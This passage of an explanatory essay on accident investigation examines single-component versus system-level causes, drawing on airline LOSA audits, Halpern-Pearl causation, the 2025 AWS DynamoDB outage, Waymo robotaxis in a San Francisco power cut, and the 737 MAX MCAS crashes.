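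The group warns against a simple comparison. It chose accidents that involved control of the flight path, and 15% of 26 is only four accidents. LOSA observers note any malfunction the crew has to handle, whereas the accident figure includes only those that official investigators identified as a factor. Differences in coding can also create a gap. Communication errors between pilots appeared in almost 40% of the accidents and rarely in the LOSA data, but the group explains that it counted missed callouts and briefings as communication errors, while LOSA counted them as procedural errors. The figures are good evidence that weaknesses are common on uneventful flights, but much weaker evidence of how much each one raises the risk.

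The LOSA data on unstable approaches, in which the aircraft comes in to land outside the set limits for speed or position, avoid some of these problems because they include the outcomes. Of these approaches, 87% ended in a landing within all limits and another 10% in a safe landing that exceeded some limit, such as touching down slightly long. In the other 3%, the crew broke off and flew around again. An investigator who learns that a crash followed an unstable approach has found something important, but still has to explain why this approach ended in a crash when the others did not.

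Comparing LOSA flights with one another also avoids comparing two kinds of record. Observers rated crews poor or marginal at monitoring and cross-checking on 36% of flights without a recorded automation error, 49% of flights with one, and 62% of flights where the crew mismanaged the error and it led to further trouble. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* reports a similar pattern for deliberate departures from procedure. Flights with more of them also had more mismanaged errors and more undesired aircraft states, although the average number of threats was about the same. Poor monitoring and deliberate departures are probably real risk factors, but one observer records everything on a flight, so a bad impression of the crew could affect all the ratings.

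Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003) say the audits rest on the view that how crews manage threats and errors matters more than whether they occur. If crews make errors on most flights and still land safely, an accident investigator has to find out what normally stops those errors from doing harm, and why it failed on the accident flight.

### A few bad parts or defects everywhere

In July 2025 Hochstein published *Component defects*, a short post with two diagrams of the same imaginary system. The first represents the search for root causes. A few components are red because they contain defects that could cause an incident, so engineers should find and improve them. The second represents resilience engineering, and nearly everything in it is red. It illustrates the point he later made about GitHub, that a running system already has defects.

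The post has no data, and its diagrams are deliberately simplified. But they predict different defect rates in working machines, which a company can check by inspection. The robot company found worn sensors on 792 of its 990 uneventful trips, which fits the red diagram better. If it had found them on only 2, the diagram with a few bad parts would describe its fleet better. The LOSA figures suggest that airline cockpits also resemble the red diagram, at least if crew errors count as defects.

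Hochstein also infers that, if defects are everywhere, concentrating on one component will not improve reliability much. This does not follow, because how common a defect is does not determine how much harm it does. The worn sensor was present on 80% of trips, and replacing it might still halve the accidents. The inference is safer when a system has hundreds of different defects and each contributes to only a few incidents, which may be what Hochstein has in mind.

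### Judging when the outcome is known

Investigators who examine a failed part already know how the trip ended, and this affects their judgement. Woods and Cook review two groups of experiments on this. In studies of outcome bias, researchers give people the same description of what someone did, but randomly assign it a bad or a neutral ending. People who read the bad ending judge the same decision more severely. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) ran this test with anaesthesiologists, who consistently rated care as substandard when the patient came to harm, and identical care as up to standard when the outcome was neutral.

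Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after learning what happened, that it was always likely. In experiments Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, participants read about a historical event and estimated the probabilities of several possible outcomes. Fischhoff told some of them that one of these outcomes had happened and asked them to ignore this. They still rated that outcome as more likely than other participants did. Fischhoff gave different groups different outcomes, so the effect could not come from one outcome being more plausible. Later work found the same effect even when researchers warned people about the bias. Other experiments showed that people overestimate what they and others would have known beforehand, and misremember their own predictions.

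A gauge gives the same reading of sensor wear whether or not a cyclist was hurt. But the bias can affect an engineer's judgement of whether that much wear was acceptable, or whether the technician should have seen where it would lead. Applying the experiments to hardware extends them somewhat, since they tested judgements about events and people's decisions. Woods and Cook acknowledge that there are few data on how people with a stake in a real failure react to it.

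Hindsight can also bias explanations that blame the organisation. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) includes a parable in which "enlightened" people refuse to blame an operator for entering a wrong number and blame managers and designers instead. When someone in the crowd reminds them that they too have hindsight, they don't know what to reply. Similarly, an analyst who criticises the robot company for inspecting its fleet every three months is judging that schedule with knowledge of what happened to the cyclist. One partial remedy is to have an engineer grade the sensor from the accident alongside sensors from uneventful trips, without knowing which is which.

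### Two faults and the but-for test

Counting trips shows how often a flaw accompanies accidents, but not whether it caused a particular one. Determining that requires the counterfactual test already applied to the robot. Lawyers call this the "but-for" test, and *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) describes it as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases, which concern liability for harm. The test fails in some cases with two faults.

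The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a more general account, which describes a situation with variables and equations that specify how the variables depend on each other. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) illustrates it with a forest fire. Lightning strikes (L = 1), an arsonist drops a match (M = 1), and the forest burns (F = 1). If the fire needs both, the equation is F = min(L, M). Setting either variable to 0 prevents the fire, so both are but-for causes. If either is enough, the equation is F = max(L, M). Removing just one then changes nothing, because the other still burns the forest, so the but-for test identifies no cause.

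Halpern's revised definition avoids this result by allowing a cause to consist of several conditions together. A set of conditions X is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three requirements:

1. The conditions in X and the outcome all actually occurred.
2. If X had been different, while some chosen set of other variables (possibly none) kept the values they actually had, the outcome would not have occurred.
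3. No smaller part of X meets the first two requirements.

When either the lightning or the match would have been enough on its own, the two together are the cause, and each is only part of it. Holding other variables fixed is allowed for cases in which one cause takes effect before another can. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle without her throw, so her throw fails the but-for test. But Billy's rock did not actually hit. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. No similar step makes Billy's throw a cause.

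A worn sensor may or may not be a but-for cause of the robot rolling off the kerb. If the fall required both the worn sensor and the software disregarding the camera, each fault is a but-for cause. But if the wheels were also sliding on wet leaves, and either problem alone would have carried the robot over the edge, replacing the sensor would not have helped the cyclist.

*Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) works through the same two fires and adds Halpern's measure of responsibility, which is 1 divided by the number of conditions in the cause plus the number held fixed. If either fire alone was enough to burn the forest, the lightning and the match each score 1/2. If it took both fires, each scores 1. The scores of the faults therefore don't have to add up to a fixed total, and proving that the sensor scores 1 does not lower the camera software's score.

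A cause may also fail to be an explanation. *Causes and Explanations* discusses a forest fire started by two arsonists with a match each. If it takes both matches to burn the forest, each arsonist is a cause, but under reasonable assumptions about what the person asking knows, neither alone explains the fire. If one match would have been enough, either arsonist alone does explain it. On this account, an explanation depends on what the listener already knows. "The sensor was worn" may be all an engineer needs to hear if she knows that the robot was ignoring its camera, but it explains much less to a city official who assumes that the camera was working as a backup.

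Whether the definition counts something as a cause depends on which variables the analyst includes. Halpern shows that adding variables for how the fire started can turn a part of a cause into a cause. The choice of variables therefore limits the findings, just as the choice of system boundary does. Halpern also restricts the definition to models without feedback loops. If staff ignore alarms because most are false, and engineers respond by adding more alarms, the analyst has to divide that loop into separate moments before applying the definition.

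### Removing obstacles from a simulated crash

In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) apply this framework to a self-driving car that crashes on a track full of obstacles. They treat the car's neural network controller as a black box, so they can only change the obstacles, rerun the simulation and see whether the same crash occurs.

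A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces the crash on an otherwise empty track. A necessary explanation is a minimal set whose removal from the original track prevents that crash. In one example, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to cause the crash, and so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 doesn't prevent the crash, because 1, 5 and 6 still cause it. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it, although those two alone could not cause it. An engineer needs a sufficient explanation to reproduce a failure and a necessary one to prevent it, and neither can be worked out from the other.

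Checking every possible set would take too many simulations, so the method removes random groups of obstacles, keeps the smallest groups that change the outcome, and ranks the obstacles by estimated responsibility. It then removes obstacles in that order until the crash no longer occurs, and restores any obstacles it didn't need to remove. Yaacov and colleagues tested it in two driving simulators, LiteRacer and the more demanding MetaDrive, with 100 crashes on each of 15 track configurations and 15 to 19 obstacles per track. They did not allow the method to remove the obstacle that the car hit, since this would trivially prevent the crash.

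The method needed fewer simulation runs than an exhaustive search in every setting, though the reduction varied widely. On one LiteRacer track with 18 obstacles, the average fell from 264 runs to 60, while on a MetaDrive curve with 19 obstacles it fell only from 340 to 324. Yaacov and colleagues also used the explanations to find small changes to a track that would avoid the crash. With 400 runs, this always succeeded in LiteRacer. Random changes did too, but the successful ones were larger. In MetaDrive, the method did not always succeed, but it did so more often than random changes or DeCaF, an earlier method that learns from past simulations.

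The obstacles are the only "elements" in these explanations. Sets of them can capture joint effects, as with obstacles 1 and 3, but an interaction is not itself an element that the method can remove. In principle, an analyst could add a sensor fault or a software setting if the simulator could switch it on and off. An inspection schedule or an assistant's habit of ignoring warnings would be hard to add in this way. The experiments also do not examine the inside of the car, so they show which surroundings the controller handles badly but not why. The definition requires only that the car no longer fail in the same way, so a set of obstacles can count as a necessary explanation even if the car hits a different obstacle once the set is removed.

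### When one defect does explain an accident

Defenders of component findings are right that a but-for cause is a real cause, even if many other robots had the same flaw and returned safely. The base rates show only that the sensor's flaw leaves much of this accident unexplained. In other accidents, a single defect explains almost everything, and an investigator who insisted on a more complicated explanation would be wrong. Three tests help identify such a defect.

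A defect that explains accidents should be rare on trips without accidents. Suppose the company had found a cracked axle in 9 of the 10 accidents and on only 1 of the 990 uneventful trips. The accident rate would be 90% with a cracked axle and 0.1% without one. The cracked axle would then almost entirely explain why those nine trips failed and others did not.

This test needs care with design faults, which every machine in a fleet shares. Suppose the robots' software cannot recognise yellow kerbs, and the robots met yellow kerbs on only nine of 1,000 trips and rolled off every time. The fault explains those nine accidents very well, even though it was present on every trip and so appears to be as common in successes as in accidents. The company should count only the trips on which the fault could have mattered. It should also state which cases it is comparing, because the yellow kerb explains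 why the robot failed on this trip and not on the previous one, while the software explains why this robot failed and a competitor's did not.

Removing the defect should also prevent the failure under varied conditions. The company can repeat the trip with a sound part, on a test site or in a simulator, and vary the light, speed, load and pavement condition. With a new wheel sensor, the robot might stop on a dry night but not on wet leaves. The worn sensor would then have been a but-for cause of the accident on the dry night, but that finding would be a poor guide to preventing the next accident.

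Finally, the same failure should not happen in another way. Removing obstacle 3 from the simulated track fails this test because obstacle 1 leads to the same crash. A simulation can reveal only the causes of failure its designers included, so a company may not discover others until it returns the repaired machine to service, as robotaxi operators do after a software recall.

All three tests are matters of degree. The worn sensor does badly on them but is still worth replacing. The cracked axle would do well if a sound axle also prevented the crash in varied conditions and no other fault took its place. "The axle broke" would then be a good explanation of why the robot crashed, though not of why the company didn't notice the crack.

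Checking whether a flaw is rare in successful operations is often simple, but it requires records that few organisations keep. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found that most safety data describe things that went wrong, and that very few sources record how pilots and controllers overcome difficulties. The robot company could start by spending an afternoon inspecting twenty robots that had returned safely. If about sixteen had worn sensors, its engineers would know that a worn sensor did not fully explain the accident.

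## Failures that belong to no single component

Woods's last premise, that some causes of accidents lie in interactions and in pressures on the whole system, still needs evidence. The best evidence would be an accident in which every component did what its designers specified.

### Reliability and safety

Nancy Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* describes an accident of this kind at a chemical plant in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of water that cooled it. The programmers had instructions to make the computer sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were if any fault occurred in the plant. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, so it sounded the alarm and froze the controls. By coincidence, catalyst had just entered the reactor and the computer had only begun to increase the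 cooling water, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, a relief valve opened, and the contents escaped into the air.

Leveson says no component failed. The low oil was arguably a minor fault, but it could not have caused the overheating by itself. The computer and the valve worked as specified, and more reliable versions would have produced the same accident.

Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* distinguishes reliability from safety, two properties that engineers often confuse. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a test bench, but cannot tell whether the valve is safe without knowing what plant it will go into.

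Reliable components can make up an unsafe system. The accepted explanation for the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander is that its landing legs produced brief false signals when they unfolded during the descent. Engineers knew that the legs did this. The software took these signals to mean that the craft had landed, so it shut down the engines and the craft fell. Both the legs and the software met their requirements.

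A system can also be safe but unreliable. A delivery robot that locks its wheels whenever two sensors disagree would rarely hurt anyone, but it would often fail to deliver its parcels. Operators who ignore a procedure are unreliable by definition, but they sometimes prevent an accident because the procedure doesn't suit the situation. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators followed their training and made the accident worse.

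Sometimes improving one property harms another. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it may do more damage when it does burst because the pressure inside is higher.

We can reasonably call the instruction to freeze every control defective, and a critic could conclude that the reactor's software was a weak component. But nobody could have found the defect by examining the computer alone, because freezing the controls is harmless when nothing is heating up.

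### Complexity and coupling

After studying Three Mile Island, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory that uses two properties to explain which systems are prone to such accidents. The first is interactive complexity, which *Beyond Normal Accidents* defines as the potential for unfamiliar, unplanned or unexpected interactions between components. Perrow's *Accidents, Normal* lists shared connections, feedback loops and instruments that measure a process only indirectly among the features that produce it. The second is tight coupling, which means the system has little slack. Operators cannot delay a step, change the order or easily find a substitute, so a disturbance spreads before anyone can stop it.

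A system can be tightly coupled without being complex, or the reverse. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so when part of it fails, engineers can understand what is happening even if they can't prevent the flood. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can replace an absent lecturer and a dean can reverse a bad decision next term. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. At Three Mile Island, four failures coincided, and Perrow argues that the staff could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together they produced readings that were correct but misleading. Perrow calls this a system accident, and he describes such accidents as "normal" because a complex, tightly coupled system cannot avoid them forever.

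Leveson borrows the term "system accident" from Perrow but applies it more widely. Perrow's system accidents begin with several small failures, whereas hers can happen without any component failing. Perrow considers system accidents rare and component failures far more common. He does not count Bhopal, Chernobyl or the space shuttle Challenger as system accidents, because he thinks people made large, avoidable mistakes in each. Leveson holds that most accidents involving software are system accidents. Neither supports the estimate with a count. They may disagree partly because they have different machines in mind, since pipes and pumps wear out while software generally keeps doing what its code specifies.

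Backup components can add complexity. Perrow reports political scientist Scott Sagan's argument that redundancy may do more harm than good. Leveson gives the example of a NASA experimental aircraft that used two versions of its control software. Every software problem in flight tests came from the system added to manage the two versions, not from the control software itself.

### Three patterns of breakdown

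Perrow's theory is about which systems are vulnerable. Woods and Branlat's *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail* identifies three patterns in how systems break down, using examples from urban firefighting and crisis management.

In the first, which they call decompensation, disturbances keep arriving until the system has used up its capacity to adapt. It falls behind and becomes less able to respond to each new problem. A remote assistant who can deal with five stuck robots at once may manage four without visible strain, then lose track of all of them when a sixth and seventh need help.

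In the second kind of failure, people or machines work at cross-purposes. Each acts sensibly for its role, but the combined effect is harmful. One example is the loop in which staff ignore alarms and engineers respond by adding more.

In the third, a system keeps doing what worked in the past after conditions have changed. Inspecting the robots every three months may have been enough when they travelled beside an empty gutter.

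These patterns describe how a system breaks down but do not predict when it will. They are still useful to an investigator because each can occur without a broken part.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, much of Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, stopped working properly in its Northern Virginia region. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the trouble began with DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. Programs find the database through DNS, the internet's directory, which translates names into numerical addresses. If the database's entry is empty, programs cannot open new connections to it.

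AWS keeps that entry up to date automatically. A program called the DNS Planner regularly produces a new plan, which lists the machines that should receive traffic. Programs called DNS Enactors then write the plan into the directory. Three Enactors run independently in separate locations, so that the others can continue if one fails. Two of them, here called A and B, emptied the entry in the following way:

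1. Enactor A checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and started to apply it, but unusual delays slowed it down.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and Enactor B quickly applied one of them.
3. Enactor B then began its routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. At the same time, Enactor A reached the database's main entry and wrote its old plan over the new one. Its check was out of date by then, and it had no instruction to check again.
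5. Enactor B's clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the active one. This removed every address from the entry and left the records so inconsistent that no Enactor could apply another plan.

AWS identifies the root cause of the database failure as a race condition, an error that occurs only when two processes happen to act in a particular order. Checking a plan before applying it and deleting old plans afterwards are both sensible, and a single Enactor would have done both without trouble. The race was possible only because AWS ran several Enactors for resilience, which fits Sagan's warning about redundancy.

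The database errors began at 11:48 PM. Engineers repaired the directory by hand by 2:25 AM, and customers could connect again by 2:40 AM, 172 minutes after the errors began. According to AWS's timeline, the whole event lasted 872 minutes, until 2:20 PM, so the database errors took up about 20% of it.

### What kept the outage going

The database failure had created backlogs that took up much of the remaining time. The first was in EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. A management program holds a "lease" on each physical server and renews it by checking the server every few minutes. These checks need the database, so leases gradually expired while it was unreachable. Existing virtual servers kept running, but EC2 could not start new ones on a physical server without a lease.

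When the database returned, the managers tried to renew a very large number of leases at once. The attempts took so long that they timed out, and the managers put them back in the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse".

A program can get stuck this way without malfunctioning. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a manager processes 100 lease requests a minute and each request expires after five minutes. If 400 requests are waiting, the manager finishes them all in four minutes. If 2,000 are waiting, it finishes the first 500 and the other 1,500 expire. Then 1,500 new attempts join the queue behind the expired ones. If the manager still has to work through the expired requests, that takes 15 minutes, and the new attempts expire in the meantime. The manager works at full speed but never completes another lease. If engineers emptied the queue and admitted 400 requests every four minutes,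 all 2,000 servers would have leases in 20 minutes.

AWS's engineers did something similar. They had no established procedure for this situation and first tried several other remedies. They then limited incoming work at 4:14 AM and restarted some of the managers, which cleared the queues. By 5:28 every server had a lease.

That success exposed another backlog, in the program that sends each new virtual server the network configuration it needs. The program had hours of delayed changes to process, and from 6:21 it fell noticeably behind, so new servers started without a working network connection. It did not catch up until 10:36.

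The unconnected servers then disrupted the load balancers, which spread traffic across many machines. A separate system checks those machines and removes any that fail. It was adding new servers before their network configuration arrived, so the same machine would fail a check, pass the next one and fail again. The constant changes overloaded the checking system, and the resulting delays triggered an automatic response that took more capacity out of service, although much of the equipment was healthy. Removing a machine that fails a check is normally sensible, but here it hindered the recovery. At 9:36 engineers switched off the automatic response and returned the healthy machines to service.

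The recovery measures also delayed the return to normal service. The limits that had let the lease managers recover caused some customers' requests to fail, and engineers began to relax them only at 11:23. EC2 fully recovered at 1:50 PM.

The 20% figure is a share of time and does not measure how much of the outage the race condition caused. Without the race, none of the later trouble would have happened that night, so the race was a but-for cause of all 872 minutes. But repairing it ended only the first stage. If something else had made the database unreachable for as long, the leases would probably have expired and the managers would have faced the same queue. AWS therefore committed not only to fixing the race condition but also to testing lease recovery, limiting incoming work based on queue length, and capping how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

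### Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the outage caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the backlog left some cars waiting and added to the congestion.

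Waymo (2026) reported in a later filing to the state regulator that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 PM. Signals began to fail around noon, but the cars had no notable difficulty with them for several hours. At about 5 PM, requests rose far above their usual volume and answers slowed down. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 PM. It counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, and in more than 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself. Not all the stops were at dark signals, and some were ordinary traffic delays. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, but that figure must be the number of stops, since there were only 829 cars.

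*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo stopped it on the way. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The agency found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It cautions that the cars' effects are hard to separate from those of the power cut, and that busy staff probably left many incidents unrecorded.

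The cars' requests for confirmation cannot fully explain the jams, because the same cars had been crossing dark signals with the same software since noon. According to Waymo, the difference at about 5 PM was the number of requests. But the sun also set at about that time, which may have made the software's judgments less certain, and there had been trouble earlier, when firefighters arriving at the substation at about 2:20 PM had to move a Waymo out of the way.

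All three of Woods and Branlat's patterns fit the evening. The remote assistants fell behind. Each car stopped for safety, but together they obstructed an ambulance. The confirmation requests were also out of date. Waymo had introduced them as a precaution when its service was new, and had found they worked in smaller outages. It later said it was adapting them to its current scale.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, the company may have to move one car before another, which is difficult if it treats each car as independent. His possible explanations included a loss of mobile communications and cars that rejected the assistants' advice. Waymo's account supports another of them, that the assistants received more requests than they could handle. But neither its post nor its filing gives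 the number of requests, the number of assistants on duty or the waiting times. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in January the company would not tell the regulator how many cars had stalled, calling the number a trade secret. It later released the count of stops voluntarily.

### A queue in which everyone does their job

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the number of remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time at about 70, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. One assistant for every 43 cars can be enough on an ordinary day, when cars need help at different times, but a power cut makes many cars need help at once.

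The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose that 40 assistants are on duty and each answers one request a minute, as the job requires, so that together they can handle 40 a minute. On a normal evening 30 requests a minute arrive and no queue builds up. Then the lights go out and 60 a minute arrive. After 15 minutes, the number of cars waiting is

(60 − 40) × 15 = 300,

and a car that sends a new request will wait

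300 ÷ 40 = 7.5 minutes.

Every car has met its specification by stopping when it was unsure and asking for help, and every assistant has answered one request a minute. A manager who reviewed their records would find nothing wrong, but a car could still block a junction for seven and a half minutes.

The queue keeps growing only when requests arrive above a certain rate. At a steady 39 requests a minute it stays short, and at 41 it grows for as long as the surge lasts. If the company had been through a smaller outage with 35 requests a minute, it would have had no trouble and learned little about how the queue would behave at 60.

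The queue also outlasts the surge. When arrivals return to 30 a minute, the queue shrinks by only 10 a minute, so it takes another 30 minutes to disappear. Blocked cars could make this worse. Suppose a quarter of the answers go to cars that cannot move because another robotaxi is in front of them, and these cars have to ask again later. The assistants then clear only 30 requests a minute, the same number that arrive, so the backlog of 300 cars sustains itself after the surge ends, as happened with the server leases.

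In San Francisco, the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 PM, after Waymo had suspended its service. A slowly clearing queue would produce this pattern, although some people may have reported late, and many cars still had to drive back to a depot.

Tight coupling turned the wait into an obstruction. If a car could wait at the kerb, a delay of seven and a half minutes would annoy its passengers but block nobody. Stopping is often safe when a single car cannot determine how to proceed, but it becomes unsafe when hundreds of cars stop in traffic lanes on the same evening.

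### Whether "emergent" only means "not yet traced"

A sceptic could argue that both companies had weak components. AWS did not limit incoming work based on queue length, and Waymo had too few assistants for the evening. On this view, people call a failure emergent only until an engineer traces it to a specific fault, such as a missing rate limit or an understaffed shift. Critics' proposed remedies can seem to support this. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for rules to ensure backup remote operations in a catastrophic failure.

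Whether a company has too few assistants depends on the load. Forty are plenty for 30 requests a minute but too few for 60, and examining the assistants themselves would not show which situation the company is in. That requires knowing the load, the capacity and how long the surge will last. Similarly, an Enactor's single check is adequate if the Enactor applies its plan quickly, and a time limit on lease requests is adequate if the queue is short. San Francisco supervisor Myrna Melgar made this kind of judgement when she told KQED that Waymo's support was "adequate for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster.

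The flaw also does not lie in any single component. The invented company could prevent the queue by adding 20 assistants, or by changing the software so that cars ask a third less often. It could also make the wait much less harmful by having cars pull over first. Each remedy suggests a different weak component, so an investigator who blames staffing is only choosing one of these remedies. In its filing, Waymo reported two changes aimed mainly at load and timing. Staff now get an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and the company can mark an area as blacked out so that its cars ask less often. Neither would help much with a different kind of emergency. In November 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported traffic jams caused by robotaxis that could not navigate flooded streets.

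The sceptic is right that engineers can trace an emergent failure, as AWS did in detail, and that calling a failure emergent is no excuse for ending an investigation. The race condition is also weaker evidence for Woods's premise than the collapse of the leases. AWS calls it a latent defect, and an analyst who treats the whole DNS system as one component can fairly say that the component failed. Some of the trouble in San Francisco also came from a plain weakness in Waymo's hotline. According to SFMTA, dispatchers called it five times during an emergency in June 2025, for a total of 38 minutes, without an effective response. Waymo therefore had reason to know, six months before the power cut, that the hotline could fail in an emergency.

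Specifications can also change what counts as a component failure. A California law gave operators until 1 July 2026 to staff a phone line that connects first responders to a person within 30 seconds. Under that rule, a dispatcher's 53 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold, would be an ordinary failure to meet a requirement. So the claim that "no component failed" always depends on the written requirements. But to meet the 30-second rule, a company still has to estimate how many dispatchers might call at once during a blackout or an earthquake, and it cannot learn that by inspecting the phone line.

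## Aircraft automation: the faulty sensor and the system around it

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights a sensor on the left side of the aircraft gave a false reading, and flight-control software responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The failed component could be the sensor, the software, the crew or Boeing's design process, depending on where an investigator draws the system boundary. The accidents are a hard test for Woods's argument, because changing one component, the software, so that it checked the aircraft's other sensor would probably have prevented both.

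### How MCAS worked

The MAX is the fourth generation of an aircraft that US regulators first certified in 1967. It has larger engines than its predecessors, and in some manoeuvres they tend to push the nose up. Boeing compensated with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, a function in the flight control computer. MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls, or loses lift. The MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one of them.

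If the reading was too high while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. It stopped after about ten seconds. Pilots could interrupt it with thumb switches that moved the stabiliser electrically, but five seconds after they let go, MCAS started again if the reading was still high. In *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making, 2024), Dekker and Woods point out that MCAS also moved the stabiliser faster than the thumb switches could move it back. Two cutout switches disabled MCAS by disconnecting the electric power, but this also disabled the thumb switches, so pilots had to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand.

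Before the first accident, pilots did not know that MCAS existed. According to Dekker and Woods, the manuals and training did not describe it by name.

### Lion Air flight 610

The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces the first accident to a repair made the day before, when a Lion Air mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced the aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor with a refurbished one. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the replacement gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled against it. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat recognised what was happening and told them to use the cutout switches. They regained control and landed safely.

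The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the stabiliser or the cutout switches. The next morning another crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta as flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the crew dealt with many confusing alerts. The aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

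After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines to have crews use the cutout switches if the stabiliser moved by itself. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 did so on 10 March 2019, and still lost the aircraft. EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the official report of Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau, gives the sequence to the second:

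1. At 05:38:44, just after lift-off, the left sensor's reading began to climb and soon reached 74.5 degrees. The right sensor never showed more than 15.3. The captain's control column started shaking to warn of a stall, and shook almost until the end.
2. At 05:40:00 the flaps finished retracting with the autopilot off, and MCAS activated. In nine seconds it moved the stabiliser from 4.6 units to 2.1, on a scale where 4 is neutral and lower values push the nose down. The captain was pulling back with a force of about 90 pounds.
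3. At 05:40:14 he used the thumb switches for two seconds, which brought the stabiliser up to 2.3.
4. At 05:40:22 MCAS activated again. This time the captain held the switches for nine seconds, which cut MCAS short and returned the stabiliser to 2.3.
5. At about 05:40:38, after the first officer had twice suggested it, the crew used the cutout switches. MCAS issued another command five seconds later, but the stabiliser did not move.
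6. For the next two and a half minutes the stabiliser stayed far out of position. The nose rose when both pilots pulled and fell when only one did.
7. At about 05:43:11 electric power to the stabiliser returned, and the crew used the thumb switches again. Five seconds after they stopped, MCAS moved the stabiliser to 1 unit. The aircraft dived, and the recorders stopped at about 05:43:44.

All 157 people on board died. The procedure told crews to correct the stabiliser with the hand wheel after cutting power to its motor, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to do so. The right-hand instruments, which were accurate, showed 267 knots during the first MCAS activation and 332 knots when the crew cut the power. The force of the air grows roughly with the square of speed, so it was pressing on the tail about 55% harder. Pulling back on the control column also loaded the tail in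 a way that made the wheel harder to turn. The pilots could have slowed down, but they could not easily stop pulling because the nose would have dropped.

### Where investigators drew the boundary

If the boundary encloses only the sensor, the cause of each crash is a sensor failure. The Lion Air aircraft's sensor was miscalibrated, and nobody noticed when the mechanic installed it, according to AVweb's *Lion Air*. A Florida company had rebuilt the sensor, and the FAA revoked that company's repair certificate in October 2019. Stricter checks on refurbished sensors would probably have saved flight 610, but they would not have helped flight 302, whose aircraft had no known technical problems. The Ethiopian bureau suspected an electrical fault in that aircraft's sensor, while the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) suspected a bird strike. Sensors on the outside of an aircraft will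 sometimes fail for either reason. Better sensors would still leave in place software that could force the nose down based on a single sensor's reading.

A wider boundary includes both the sensor and MCAS, and the fault becomes a design without redundancy. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) lists this reliance on a single sensor among the nine contributing factors that Indonesian investigators identified. The investigators counted any factor whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. This standard is looser than the but-for test, so the list does not rule out that removing one factor alone would have prevented the crash. The repair is to compare the two sensors, which leaves in place whatever allowed Boeing to build MCAS without that comparison.

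#### The pilots

The best evidence that pilot response mattered comes from the previous flight, to Jakarta, which landed with the same aircraft, sensor and software as flight 610. Any explanation of why flight 610 crashed when that flight did not has to include what the crews knew and did. MCAS explains why the MAX crashed in a way that earlier 737s, which did not have it, had not. These explanations answer different questions, both of them legitimate, and much of the dispute over the accidents comes from treating one explanation as a denial of the other.

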